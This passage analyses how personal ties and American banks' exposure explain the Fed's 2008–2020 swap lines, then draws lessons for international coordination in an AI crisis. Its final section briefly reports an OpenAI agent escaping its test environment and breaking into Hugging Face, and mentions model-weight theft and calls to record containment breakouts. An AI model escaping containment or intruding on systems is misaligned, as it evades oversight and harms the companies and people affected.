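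Kevin Warsh, now the Fed's chairman, belonged to the small group with which Bernanke prepared decisions in 2007 and 2008. He was also on the FOMC when it reopened the swap lines in 2010, so he knows their history better than Powell did in 2020. He travelled to Europe just over a month after taking office and left a mostly good impression. *Foreign central banks embrace Warsh's shift to less guidance* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Warsh and other central bankers agreed to give markets less guidance about future policy. At Jackson Hole he posed for the customary photograph with the governor of the Bank of Canada, despite Trump's bitter trade war with Canada.

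The Europeans seem to like Warsh but still worry, reasonably, because the danger they describe comes from President Trump, whose actions Warsh could not guarantee. In 2008 Bernanke could promise dollars to a colleague because the FOMC would probably support him and the administration left the decision to the Fed. A good relationship with the chairman helps less if either condition no longer holds.

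### The Treasury's lines and the pressure on the Fed

The Treasury can lend to foreign governments through its own Exchange Stabilization Fund, which the Treasury secretary controls with the president's approval. In October 2025 the secretary, Scott Bessent, used it to give Argentina a $20 billion swap line shortly before the country's midterm elections. Trump, a political ally of Argentina's president, Javier Milei, said the United States would not be generous if Milei's side lost. Argentina borrowed about $2.5 billion and had repaid it by January 2026.

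Argentina would have struggled to meet the criteria that Sheets gave the FOMC in 2008, which included low inflation and sound public finances. The role of a personal alliance was also much clearer than in any of the Fed's decisions, because Trump publicly linked the support to Milei's success.

South Korea's request that year was also political. The Trump administration wanted it to invest $350 billion in the United States as part of a trade deal. The South Korean government feared that finding so many dollars would cause a currency crisis, so it asked for a swap line. It did not get one, and the two sides agreed to limit the cash payments to $20 billion a year. The Fed's lines had helped South Korea's banks through a panic in 2008 and 2020, a very different purpose from protecting the country against the cost of a trade agreement.

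Two days after the yen purchase, Treasury Secretary Bessent also wrote that the Fed should raise the $60 billion limit on what each foreign authority can borrow against its Treasury securities. Japan then announced plans to use the facility to pay for further intervention. *The FIMA Cap and the Fed's Balance Sheet* (Money, Banking and Financial Markets, 2026) opposes a higher limit because it would let a foreign government control the size of the Fed's balance sheet in the short term.

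That objection is not decisive by itself, because the Fed's unlimited swap lines have given foreign central banks the same kind of control without much harm. The purpose of the loan is a stronger reason for concern. In 2010 Fed officials agreed that the swaps were for lending to banks and not for currency intervention, and Bernanke wanted to keep the two apart. Japan would be borrowing to move the exchange rate, at the urging of the US Treasury secretary. But if Japan cannot borrow, it may sell its Treasury securities, which would tend to raise the long-term interest rates that Bessent wants to bring down.

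### Europe's alternatives

In 2025 European officials discussed pooling the dollars that central banks outside the United States hold in reserve, so that these banks could lend to one another without the Fed. A pool might cover a moderate shortage, but it would have trouble with one like that of 2008, when the ECB alone owed the Fed $291 billion, almost twice the dollar reserves that the ECB and its member banks reported in 2010. A wider group would have more money, but its members might all need dollars at once. Much of the pool would also consist of Treasury securities, which the members would have to sell or borrow against during a panic, whereas the Fed can create dollars.

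Europe could also reduce its need for dollars. In *Building the Global Euro* (September 2026), van ’t Klooster and Vallée propose a strategy to increase international use of the euro. They report that companies price 30% of the EU's exports and half of its imports in dollars. They argue that Europe as a whole would gain from using the euro more, but that no company or government wants to bear the cost of moving first.

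The ECB has its own swap lines, through which it can lend euros to other central banks as the Fed lends dollars. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Central Bank Currency Swaps Tracker* covers these lines alongside those of the Fed and China's central bank. *ECB to review swap line framework over coming months* (Koroes, 2026) reports that the ECB was preparing in November 2026 to review the framework for its lines. An official said the bank was "well aware" of the link between such lines and wider use of the euro. Foreign banks may be more willing to do business in euros if they know they can borrow them in a crisis. But European banks cannot repay dollar debts in euros, so for now the ECB depends on its line with the Fed.

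## How much personal ties explain across the cases

In 2020 the Fed offered to lend to the same fourteen central banks as in 2008, although nearly all the officials had changed. But in 2008 officials had to choose those fourteen and decide how fast to act and on what terms. Sahasrabuddhe has the most developed theory of how friendships affected these decisions. Several economists and political scientists think the interests of American banks explain the decisions better.

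### Sahasrabuddhe's theory

A lender normally judges a borrower by its assets, its debts and the price of its bonds. Sahasrabuddhe argues that these signals stop working in a severe crisis, when nobody knows what assets are worth. She borrows the economist John Maynard Keynes's distinction between risk, where the odds can be calculated, as in roulette, and uncertainty, where they can't, as with the prospect of a European war. Under uncertainty, she argues, central bankers fall back on what they know about each other.

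She defines trust as enough confidence in another person's goodwill and competence to accept the risk of being harmed without supervision. Officials build it over years through meals, meetings and phone calls.

A country that runs short of foreign currency can spend its own reserves, which may not last. It can also borrow from the IMF, which takes time and sets conditions, or directly from another central bank, which is faster and cheaper. In Sahasrabuddhe's theory, governors with strong ties to the lender get direct loans on the best terms. Governors with weaker ties may get them, but with limits and safeguards. Those without ties have to use their reserves or go to the IMF.

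Her opening example comes from the 1920s. Benjamin Strong, the head of the New York Fed, had arranged a credit for Belgium with Fernand Hautain, the governor of its central bank. Strong withdrew after learning that Hautain had not told him the bank still lacked independence from its government, and wrote that he no longer had confidence in Hautain. When Louis Franck became governor in October 1926, Montagu Norman of the Bank of England took to him at once, and the central banks soon arranged a credit.

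The Belgian story is good evidence that a governor's reputation can matter, but it shows less clearly that friendship does. Hautain had withheld information directly relevant to the loan, so even a lender who had never met him would have had reason to withdraw.

Sahasrabuddhe presents trust as one explanation among several and limits the theory to crises, since ordinary institutions can handle cooperation in calmer times. The theory also applies only to countries that are already plausible candidates because of their size and their links to American finance. For a small, poor country, she writes, even doubling the chance of a swap line would be "doubling a near-zero probability".

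For the 2008 crisis she relies mainly on interviews, which she checks against FOMC transcripts and journalists' accounts. The book draws on twenty-nine interviews, with eight named central bankers and twenty-one officials who asked for anonymity. She could not interview the leaders of the Mexican or Icelandic central banks. She thinks this does little harm, because the Fed, as the lender, was the side that had to trust the other.

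### Problems with testing it

The premise about uncertainty fits some borrowers better than others. As evidence, *This Time Is Different?* quotes Kohn, who told the FOMC in December 2007 that financial institutions were protecting themselves against "a true Knightian uncertainty", meaning one they could not price. But Kohn was talking about commercial banks. Bernanke did warn his colleagues about the first swap lines, "This may not work", but he doubted whether the policy would help, and a friend at the ECB could not have told him that. Nobody on the FOMC seems to have doubted that the ECB would repay. Doubts about repayment were more serious for Mexico and Brazil, and most serious for Iceland.

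It is also hard to say what would count against the theory. Sahasrabuddhe writes that one can neither measure trust nor predict it, so she looks for signs of it. She treats it as one sign of missing trust when a country meets the economic criteria and still gets no help. The Fed's refusal to help India then becomes evidence that India's central bank governor, Subbarao, lacked ties to the Fed, when the missing ties were supposed to explain the refusal. Her interviews about Subbarao are independent evidence of distance between him and the Fed, but most of them come from people outside the Fed.

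She also writes that without personal bonds, good economic conditions are not enough to offset the risks of lending. This is difficult to reconcile with her view that trust between institutions can produce a swap line when personal trust is absent. If institutional trust can be enough, the lines for South Korea and Singapore, where she reports no friendships, are consistent with her account, but the lack of a friendship does not explain much about India.

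Central bank governors from large financial centres meet more often, so they are more likely to become friends, and their countries are also the ones the Fed has most reason to help. Sahasrabuddhe acknowledges this overlap and argues that economic links do not systematically produce trust. But showing that trust had an effect of its own requires cases where the governors were friends and the Fed had little economic reason to help, or the reverse.

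### The interests of American banks

The rival explanation is that the Fed helped countries whose troubles could hurt American banks. If a Korean bank could not renew its dollar debts, for example, it might default on its American lenders. The Fed is responsible for financial stability at home, so it had a reason to prevent this no matter who ran the Bank of Korea.

Broz (2014), in *The Politics of Rescuing the World's Financial System*, tested this on 149 countries and currency areas, counting the euro area as one. He measured how much American banks had at stake in each in December 2007, using BIS data on their foreign claims. He then ran a probit regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

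P(swap line) = Φ(*a* + *b* × exposure)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In his simplest model Broz estimated *a* at −2.202 and *b* at 0.070. With exposure in billions of dollars, a country where American banks had claims of $10 billion had about a 7% chance of a swap line, and one where they had $50 billion had about a 90% chance. (Broz's table labels exposure as a percentage of the world total, but then the euro area, with 24%, would have had only a 30% chance.)

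Broz reports that exposure alone accounts for 59% of the variation in who got a line, and that it remained significant when he added other variables. In the model with the most variables, the probability of getting a line rose from 13% for a country with $1 billion of American claims to 57% for one with $41 billion. That model has seven explanatory variables and only 33 countries, so the exact figures are fragile.

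Some of his other results support the Fed's own account of its criteria. Countries with high inflation over the previous decade were less likely to get a line, as one would expect if the Fed wanted well-run partners. A country's size mattered in one version of the analysis but not in others, and trade with the United States made no clear difference.

The result on inflation also bears on trust. The journalist Neil Irwin, whom Broz cites, thinks Fed officials trusted central bankers who had shown that they could manage an economy. The Fed could form this kind of trust without personal ties, because a country's inflation record is public.

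Aizenman and Pasricha (2010), in *Selective swap arrangements and the global financial crisis*, had already asked why the Fed chose Mexico, Brazil, South Korea and Singapore from among the emerging economies. They too found that American banks' exposure was the most important criterion. Broz notes that trade did not help explain the choice in their smaller group either. Aizenman, Jinjarak and Park (2011), in *Evaluating Asian Swap Arrangements*, give trade more weight, concluding that only countries with significant trade and financial links could expect a swap line.

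Daniel McDowell reached a similar conclusion in a 2012 qualitative study of the Fed's lending abroad. According to Sahasrabuddhe, McDowell saw the lines as a unilateral defence of American power and financial interests. She objects that a swap needs two parties and that foreign central bankers often approached the Fed first. This is true, but the Fed could still have chosen which requests to accept based on its own interests.

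*Why Did the US Federal Reserve Unprecedentedly Offer Swap Lines to Emerging Market Economies* offers a different political explanation, that the United States wanted closer ties with large emerging economies as the G20 became more important. The explanation fits Mexico, Brazil and South Korea, but Singapore is not a member of the G20. India, Indonesia and Turkey are members, but the Fed refused them swap lines.

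Sahasrabuddhe herself had once argued instead that the Fed favored emerging economies that shared its preference for open capital markets. Several theories can fit the choice of only four countries.

### A harder test among the applicants

Most of the 149 countries in Broz's study were never plausible candidates for a swap line. American banks' exposure easily separates Mexico from a small, poor country, but Sahasrabuddhe would agree that friendship could not have helped the poor country get a line. Broz also did not know which countries had asked for a line, so some may have none in his data because they never wanted one.

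Sahasrabuddhe's chapter allows a better comparison because it ranks nineteen applicants by how much American banks had at stake in them. It leaves out Britain and the euro area, where American banks had the most at stake. A rule of approving the eleven highest-ranked applicants and refusing the other eight would match sixteen of the Fed's nineteen decisions, compared with twelve for a rule of approving everyone. The test is generous to the first rule because its cut-off was chosen with the decisions already known, but it covers only countries that wanted a line.

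The exposure rule fails for Sweden and New Zealand, which got swap lines despite low exposure, and for India, which ranked fifth in exposure and got none. A preference for rich countries with sound banks would explain the lines to Sweden and New Zealand. Sahasrabuddhe reports no friendship between either country's governor and the Fed's leaders, so personal ties do not help explain them. India is therefore the only exception that her theory might explain.

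Mexico ranked second, behind only Japan. Sahasrabuddhe treats Mexico's swap line as a puzzle, because the country needed dollars less than others did and European groups owned most of its large banks. But American banks had more at stake in Mexico than in seventeen of the other applicants, which gave the Fed a reason to help regardless of personal ties.

Some things remain unexplained. Mexico and Brazil had higher inflation than India, Chile or Peru, which should have counted against them. The Fed also refused Chile, Iceland, India and Turkey, although all four were among the fifteen economies with the largest dollar shortages. Because Broz's test covers only whether a country got a line, it cannot explain why Europe waited until December 2007, why Japan got a line again in 2010 when it hardly needed one, or why the Fed had to approve each Mexican drawing but not New Zealand's.

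### Allen's case for events

Allen thinks Sahasrabuddhe consistently gives personal relationships too much credit and "the march of events" too little. He accepts that the swap lines were useful. He and Richhild Moessner say, in a passage quoted in Perry's *The Federal Reserve's Questionable Legal Basis for Foreign Central Bank Liquidity Swaps* (2020), that several recipient countries would have had "much more severe" problems without them.

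Two of Allen's examples come from Sahasrabuddhe's chapters on the interwar period. She blames Poland's trouble borrowing abroad in the 1920s partly on Norman's contempt for Émile Moreau, who ran the Bank of France. Allen replies that Norman tried to block the loans because he thought badly of Poland itself, and that Poland got the money anyway.

She also thinks central banks would have cooperated much more closely in the 1930s if Strong had not died in 1928. But Allen points out that the Great Depression discredited the gold standard and the central bankers who had defended it. Finance ministries took control of exchange rates, and within the Fed, power shifted from New York to the board in Washington. Even if Strong had lived and kept his friendships, he and his friends would have been less able to help each other.

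This argument also applies to 2008. After Lehman failed, central bankers needed dollars at the same time, whether or not they had friends at the Fed, and the Fed had its own reasons to supply dollars.

Allen also compares the Fed with the IMF, which lent a net $18 billion in 2008 while the Fed lent $530 billion through swaps. He attributes the difference to procedure, because IMF loans need approval from a board that represents the member countries. This partly supports Sahasrabuddhe, who also argues that central bankers bypass large institutions because those institutions are slow. But a small committee with the legal power to create dollars can act quickly even if its members have no personal ties to foreign central bankers.

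Allen's other main objection is that the financial risk of a swap has little to do with the personalities of the officials who arrange it. Sahasrabuddhe disagrees, arguing that the foreign currency was poor collateral because it might collapse in the same crisis, and that the Fed therefore reduced its risk by lending only to people it trusted.

Allen is right about most of the swap lines. A personal tie gives the lender little protection, because the central bank owes the debt and its governor may leave office before it falls due. A friend in charge also cannot stop his country's currency from collapsing. Personal ties matter more when the lender has to rely on what the governor says about his country's condition or his plans. Other central banks learned about the risk from Hautain's silence and from Oddsson's unkept promises.

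Allen concedes that acquaintance reduces the risks of negotiating, such as relying on someone who cannot deliver. This matters for swap lines because Trichet and Bernanke each had to win over colleagues, so each needed to know whether the other could do the same. The FOMC also accepted Ortiz's assurance that Mexico would use its own reserves first.

William McDonough, then president of the New York Fed, made the same distinction in 1996, when the FOMC was discussing whether to close its old swap lines. He said he spent about a tenth of his time attending BIS meetings, and that the personal relationships he formed there had in effect already replaced the lines. He said these relationships allowed two people who knew each other well to agree on what was in the interest of both countries. Sahasrabuddhe quotes him as saying this did not mean "that we do them a favor or they do us a favor".

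McDonough's remarks support a more modest claim than Sahasrabuddhe's, though she thinks they illustrate the central themes of her book. He thought friendship helped central bankers find a deal that both sides already had reason to want, but he did not say it would get a country a deal it would otherwise have missed. The ECB's quickly arranged swap line in September 2001 partly supports his view, although he could not be reached for most of the first afternoon.

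### Six episodes compared

If personal ties were the main influence on speed, the fastest lines should have gone to the closest friends.

| Episode | Days from need to line | Reported ties | Severity | Legal authority | Existing template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | 1 for the ECB and 3 for Britain, from the attacks | Close between King and Ferguson; unclear for the ECB | Sharp but brief | FOMC | The Fed's older swap network |
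| December 2007 | 125, from BNP Paribas's announcement | Bernanke and Trichet; Kohn and Tucker | Serious, with a lull in the autumn | FOMC | The 2001 contract |
| September 2008 | 3 for Britain, Japan and Canada; 9 for Australia and Scandinavia, from Lehman's failure | Close with Britain; less clear with Japan; none reported with Australia or Scandinavia | Extreme | Three-member subcommittee, from 16 September | Lines in use for nine months |
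| October 2008 (emerging economies) | 44, from Lehman's failure | Close with Mexico; none reported with South Korea or Singapore | Worse in South Korea and Brazil than in Mexico and Singapore | FOMC, after consulting the Treasury and the State Department | The existing lines, with new safeguards |
| May 2010 | 1 for the ECB, from Trichet's call | Bernanke with Trichet, King and Shirakawa | Serious in the euro area, slight in Japan | FOMC | Contracts that had expired three months earlier |
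| March 2020 | None for the five standing lines; 4 for nine others, from the price cut of 15 March | Powell's ties newer and untested in a crisis | Extreme | Standing lines already authorised; the other nine needed new ones | Standing contracts and the list from 2008 |

Choosing the starting dates takes some judgement. Trichet's call in 2010 came after weeks of strain, so counting from the call makes the response look faster than it was. The choice matters even more for 2007. The FOMC approved the ECB's line the day the ECB requested it, so nearly all of the 125 days passed before either side was ready to act.

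Bernanke and Trichet knew each other in both 2007 and 2008. In 2007 the ECB waited four months for its first $20 billion swap line, but in 2008 the Fed doubled the ECB's line three days after Lehman failed. The two men's acquaintance cannot explain the difference unless it had become much closer by 2008. They had certainly worked together more, which may have helped, but the dollar shortage had also grown much worse and the swap line already existed.

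The table gives two reasons to doubt that the friendship was necessary both times but had no effect until the need was great enough. Australia and the Scandinavian countries got lines within nine days of Lehman's failure without any reported friendships. And in 2020 the Fed acted very quickly under Powell, whom Sahasrabuddhe calls something of an outsider. Brad Setser of the Council on Foreign Relations gave the Fed a great deal of credit for its forceful action that spring, according to GlobalCapital's *Economist Brad Setser on swap lines*.

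An existing template was not enough by itself either, because the Fed and the ECB had the 2001 contract on file throughout the autumn of 2007 without opening a swap line. Officials responded fastest when they had a template and felt strong pressure to act. In May 2010 the pressure was milder than in 2008, but officials had used the same contracts until three months earlier.

Legal authority explains part of the difference in speed between September and October 2008. For the emerging economies, Bernanke consulted two government departments and then had to answer a sceptical committee. The Fed relied on section 14 of the Federal Reserve Act for both the slow lines and the fast ones. Perry calls that legal basis questionable, but because it was the same for both, the dispute cannot explain why some lines were faster.

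Six episodes are too few to separate all these influences statistically, but they are enough to reject the simple rule that stronger ties bring faster help. Ortiz had more friends at the Fed than any other central bank governor from an emerging economy, yet Mexico got its swap line on the same day as South Korea.

### Who asked

The best evidence that personal ties encouraged a central bank to request a swap line comes from Japan in 2010. Shirakawa had little need for dollars and thought his relationship with Bernanke made the request much easier. Asking is less risky for a governor who expects a friendly answer, especially if news of a refusal could frighten markets.

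At least seven central banks asked for swap lines and were refused, so a lack of personal ties evidently did not stop them from asking. Oddsson asked repeatedly. The Fed also sometimes approached central banks first, as in late September 2008, when its staff encouraged nine of them to seek larger lines.

Nobody knows how many central banks wanted dollars but never asked. If many governors didn't ask because they knew nobody in Washington, Sahasrabuddhe may be underestimating the effect of personal ties, because the list of applicants leaves those banks out.

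### How fast the Fed acted

Personal ties probably saved hours or days. Trichet could reach Bernanke on a Saturday, and the FOMC met the next morning. King and Kohn had discussed a British line informally before September 2008, so they had less to explain when the need became urgent.

Saving a few days can be valuable in a panic, but the largest difference in speed, between 2007 and 2008, was a matter of months. Need, preparation and the ECB's own reluctance explain that difference better than personal ties do.

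Bean is therefore partly right that central banks can do without friendships, but only slowly. His claim probably applies best to a first agreement, when the two sides have no contract to copy and neither knows what the other will accept. It applied much less once the Fed could send the same terms to nine central banks over a weekend.

### Whom the Fed chose

Economic interest is enough to explain most of the fourteen lines. The Fed would have had to help the euro area, Britain, Switzerland and Japan with almost any governors in office. Mexico's line is also less surprising because Mexico ranked high among the countries to which American banks were exposed.

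Personal ties might have mattered in close cases, and could help explain why Brazil got a swap line and India did not. American banks had more at stake in India than in Brazil, and India's inflation was lower. Sheets's doubts about India's financial system may have been enough reason to exclude it. If they were not, a better-connected governor could have secured a line. But the evidence that connections helped Brazil is one outsider's guess about Meirelles, so India's exclusion gives Sahasrabuddhe's theory little support.

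### On what terms

The terms of the swap lines are the weakest evidence that personal ties mattered. Mexico needed the Fed's approval for every drawing, while New Zealand did not. If the terms had depended on friendship, Ortiz would probably have got the better deal.

Sahasrabuddhe's theory can partly explain Mexico's terms, because it allows for safeguards when a trusted governor's economy is riskier. But it implies that South Korea and Singapore, which had no reported friendships, should have done worse than Mexico, and they got the same amount for the same period under the same conditions. The Fed seems to have set one standard for rich countries and another for emerging economies. The unlimited lines went to the central banks of countries whose commercial banks needed the most dollars.

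Concern for the other side's feelings helped spare the emerging economies from pledging Treasury securities, but all four central banks benefited, not only Ortiz's.

### How far to trust the recollections

One former Fed official brought up personal relationships before Sahasrabuddhe had asked her first question, and stressed how much it matters to be able to reach a foreign colleague by phone. The timing makes this testimony useful, though the official may have known what she was studying. But such access was not always enough, since Oddsson reached Geithner several times and Iceland still did not get a swap line.

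The participants' memories of who called whom and when agree well with other records where those exist, as with the calls to Bernanke in May 2010 and King's account of September 2001. Shirakawa's memory that Japan got its first line within days also fits the public dates.

The officials' views on whether the relationships changed the outcome are less reliable. A central banker who got a swap line after calling a friend cannot know what the Fed would have done if a stranger had called. King's comparison of the later lines with the one in 2001, for example, leaves out the ECB's long hesitation. Officials also have reason to remember their own conversations better than the staff papers their colleagues were reading.

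Sahasrabuddhe names no interviewees from South Korea, Australia or the Scandinavian central banks, so she may report no friendships there only because nobody told her about them. If such friendships existed, the swap lines arranged quickly in September 2008 would be weaker evidence against her theory.

The transcripts also have gaps. FOMC members knew that the Fed would eventually publish what they said, and they may have preferred to give economic reasons for helping a friend. Bernanke prepared many decisions in a group too small to trigger the rules on open meetings. Historians of the 1920s can read the letters between Strong and Norman, but central bankers in 2008 mostly used the telephone and email. There are no published transcripts of the ECB's side of the negotiations.

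Dated drafts of the Fed staff's list of emerging economies would show whether Mexico was already on it before Ortiz made his case in October 2008. If it was, his visit cannot be the reason it was listed. Sahasrabuddhe's account would look much stronger if the staff added Mexico only afterwards. The drafts might also show whether India was ever on the list and, if so, who took it off.

Telephone logs and emails would help show whether a governor called before or after the staff began work on a swap line. The names that the Fed blacked out in its transcripts would give a fuller list of applicants, with the dates of their requests. If the BIS has kept attendance lists for its private dinners, researchers could use them to measure ties without relying on anyone's memory. They could then compare two countries where American banks had the same amount at stake, but only one of which had a governor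 who regularly attended the dinners.

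## What the episode suggests for international coordination in an AI crisis

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and its competitor OpenAI announced that researchers testing their unreleased AI models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of this from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

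A finding like this could start an AI crisis, meaning an event in which an AI system's abilities or actions endanger people in several countries and officials have only days or weeks to respond. This one did not, since both governments said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat. A crisis could also begin with a model acting on its own. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Thieves might also copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the model without its developer's safeguards.

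*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that a crisis could bring about coordination that now looks impossible. The paper says the response to the 2008 financial crisis succeeded partly because of agencies and laws that already existed. Nobody appears to have drawn lessons for AI from the swap lines specifically. The analogy is imperfect because central banks lent money, while governments in an AI crisis would mostly share information, restrict models or repair software.

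### Where Sahasrabuddhe's argument might apply

Sahasrabuddhe thinks personal ties could matter outside finance, provided that the officials run domestic bodies whose decisions have large effects abroad, work in a technical field that outsiders find hard to follow, and face a crisis too uncertain for the usual signals to help. She suggests testing the idea in climate and nuclear policy.

AI meets the condition about reach abroad, because foreign governments that want to test the strongest American models need access that Washington can block, just as foreign banks needed dollars that only the Fed could create. In July 2026 the Trump administration began deciding which companies and other bodies could use the newest models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves.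 A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

The condition about closed, technical policymaking fits less well. The work is technical, and Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods. But central bankers could act quietly because their governments mostly left them alone, and Sahasrabuddhe thinks extensive cooperation depends on that independence. The American AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is a political body. It is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. So a British official who got on well with Clayton would still have to wonder what the president wanted.

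AI also attracts more public attention than swap lines did. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) write in *The world is not ending* that Bitcoin plunged during the week of the cryptography warnings, and that a US official felt the need to say people didn't have to hoard food.

Uncertainty is at least as great in AI as it was in finance. A central banker in 2008 could look up another country's reserves and inflation record, but an unreleased model has no public record, and a government that cannot test it has to rely on the developer or on another government. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the cryptographic discovery was new and valid, but he would not identify the algorithms, so the public had to rely on his word.

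Sahasrabuddhe also warns that interests conflict more sharply in security than among central banks, so friendship may matter less there than costly signals, which are actions that someone with hostile aims would lose too much by taking. This difference weakens the analogy considerably. Guillermo Ortiz gave up little by promising to spend Mexico's own reserves first, and the Fed believed him. A government worried about a rival's model would probably want more than a promise, such as permission to inspect the model.

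### Power to act within days

In September 2008 three Fed officials could open a swap line without asking anyone else. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, cannot make companies show it their models, so it depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

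The developers' goodwill did not guarantee the British institute access to new models. In September 2026 the White House's cyber office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share them with the institute until the US government had tested them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and defended the policy on the grounds that "they're American companies".

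The administration dropped the request in October, 17 days after it became public. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, gives no reason for the change, so it is unclear whether contacts between British and American officials helped. A meeting between Trump and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations two days before the news broke had not prevented the dispute. Seventeen days is much less than the four months the Fed and the ECB needed in 2007, but it would be a long wait after the theft of a model.

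The White House can therefore move fast, but it has relied heavily on requests and voluntary promises. In late September six American companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". On 9 October, however, Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

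Cybersecurity agencies can issue a warning within a day, but others must make most of the repairs. Company leaders have the most direct power, because they can hold back a model or shut down an agent without waiting for a committee. However, they would be judging the danger of a model that their company stands to profit from releasing.

### No equivalent of the swap line

A swap line gave foreign banks the dollars they lacked, and the two central banks reversed the exchange a few weeks later. Officials have no tool for an AI crisis that works as neatly. In the cryptography case, the closest equivalent is a set of newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. These use different mathematics and do not share the older standards' weaknesses.

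The Fed could credit the ECB's account in a day, but replacing encryption takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching their own systems several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Britain has kept its timetable, which gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Whitehouse said the newer encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, so some of the preparation had happened before anyone knew about the discovery.

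The theft of a model would be harder to repair. The Fed got its dollars back at the end of each swap, but a developer cannot recover every copy of a stolen file. Likewise, once the US National Security Agency (NSA) tells an ally how an attack works, it cannot take the knowledge back. The Fed could add partners without weakening the swap lines it already had, but governments handling a dangerous discovery have more reason to keep the group small, because each new recipient could leak it.

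Governments also have more mixed motives than the Fed did. The Fed wanted European banks to have dollars because a panic in Europe could push up American interest rates, and it gained nothing from leaving the ECB short of them. Governments similarly share an interest in repairing encryption that they all use, but a government that knows of a weakness can also use it to read other countries' messages. Whitehouse expected any use of the new discovery to remain "the domain of national security", which is more reassuring about criminals than about foreign intelligence agencies.

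### The week of the cryptography warnings

When Lehman Brothers failed, the Fed had a written contract from 2001 and nine months' experience running swaps. In late 2026, by contrast, the companies and governments seem to have improvised much of their public response.

On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some of the newer encryption standards. On Wednesday, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography already in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to newer encryption. The NSA did not say whether its warning was related to Anthropic's paper. Whitehouse told journalists on Thursday that the two were separate, and the companies explained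 their part on Saturday.

Caputo and colleagues report that even cybersecurity experts had struggled to judge how serious the threat was. A prepared announcement naming one agency to answer questions might have avoided some of the confusion, but not all of it, because officials also had to avoid helping attackers. By Saturday officials were doing better because the companies and the administration coordinated their statements. Officials could reuse that arrangement next time, as the Fed reused its contract from 2001.

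International coordination on escaped AI agents has less to build on. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which has 420 signatories, calls for an international body to record cases in which AI models break out of containment. It would require organisations to report these cases and eventually make them public.

### Who meets whom

The government institutes that test AI have an international network, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

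The network works on testing methods. It met in Seoul in July 2026 alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed its first guide to good practice. This work could be valuable in a crisis, because governments will find it hard to respond together if they cannot agree on whether a model is dangerous. But the central bank governors who met in Basel every two months ran institutions that could lend billions, whereas the British institute's staff can lose access to a model if the White House objects, however often they meet their American colleagues.

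The intelligence relationship between Britain and the United States is probably a closer parallel to the Basel dinners. The NCSC learned of the cryptographic discovery through that relationship before the companies said anything publicly. The relationship also left the Americans in control of much of the information, since Whitehouse said questions about who made the discovery were "for NSA". The companies are withholding the exact dates of their findings, so outsiders cannot tell how long Britain waited.

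Financial officials, meanwhile, have used existing forums to discuss AI risks. Governments created the Financial Stability Board after the 2008 crisis to coordinate financial regulators. By 20 April 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic unveiled its Mythos cybersecurity model, the board was collecting its members' views on the risk of autonomous cyberattacks. The subject featured heavily at that week's IMF and World Bank meetings, according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026).

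Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, took over the Bank of England during the dollar shortage of March 2020. In August he told the G20 that the effect of advanced AI on cyber risk was the most immediate concern, and urged governments to support safe release as a priority (Financial Stability Board, 2026). He also warned that G20 countries lacked systems to manage the deployment of advanced models (Reuters, *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says*, 2026). In October Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the G7 planned tabletop exercises on AI risks in finance. Officials had not set a date (EconoTimes, *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks*, 2026).

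This is good evidence that people who meet regularly can turn to a new problem quickly. However, the board coordinates financial authorities, so it can help banks prepare for attacks but has no power to make an AI company delay a model.

Company leaders may face a legal risk that central bankers did not, because their companies compete and a private agreement to slow development might break antitrust law. That risk could make them wary of frank private talks like the one Kohn and Tucker had on their walk to dinner. Anthropic and OpenAI still issued a joint statement in December, after consulting the government about what to disclose. Competitors may find it safer to coordinate when officials are involved.

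### China and other rivals

None of the Fed's fourteen swap lines went to a rival of the United States, so they offer no example of the United States rescuing one. Russia asked for a line and did not get it. China is not among the known applicants and had the world's largest foreign reserves, so its absence does not prove that the Fed would have refused. When the Fed expanded its lending again in March 2020, an essay in Prospect (2020) warned that great-power rivalry could still bring down the financial system.

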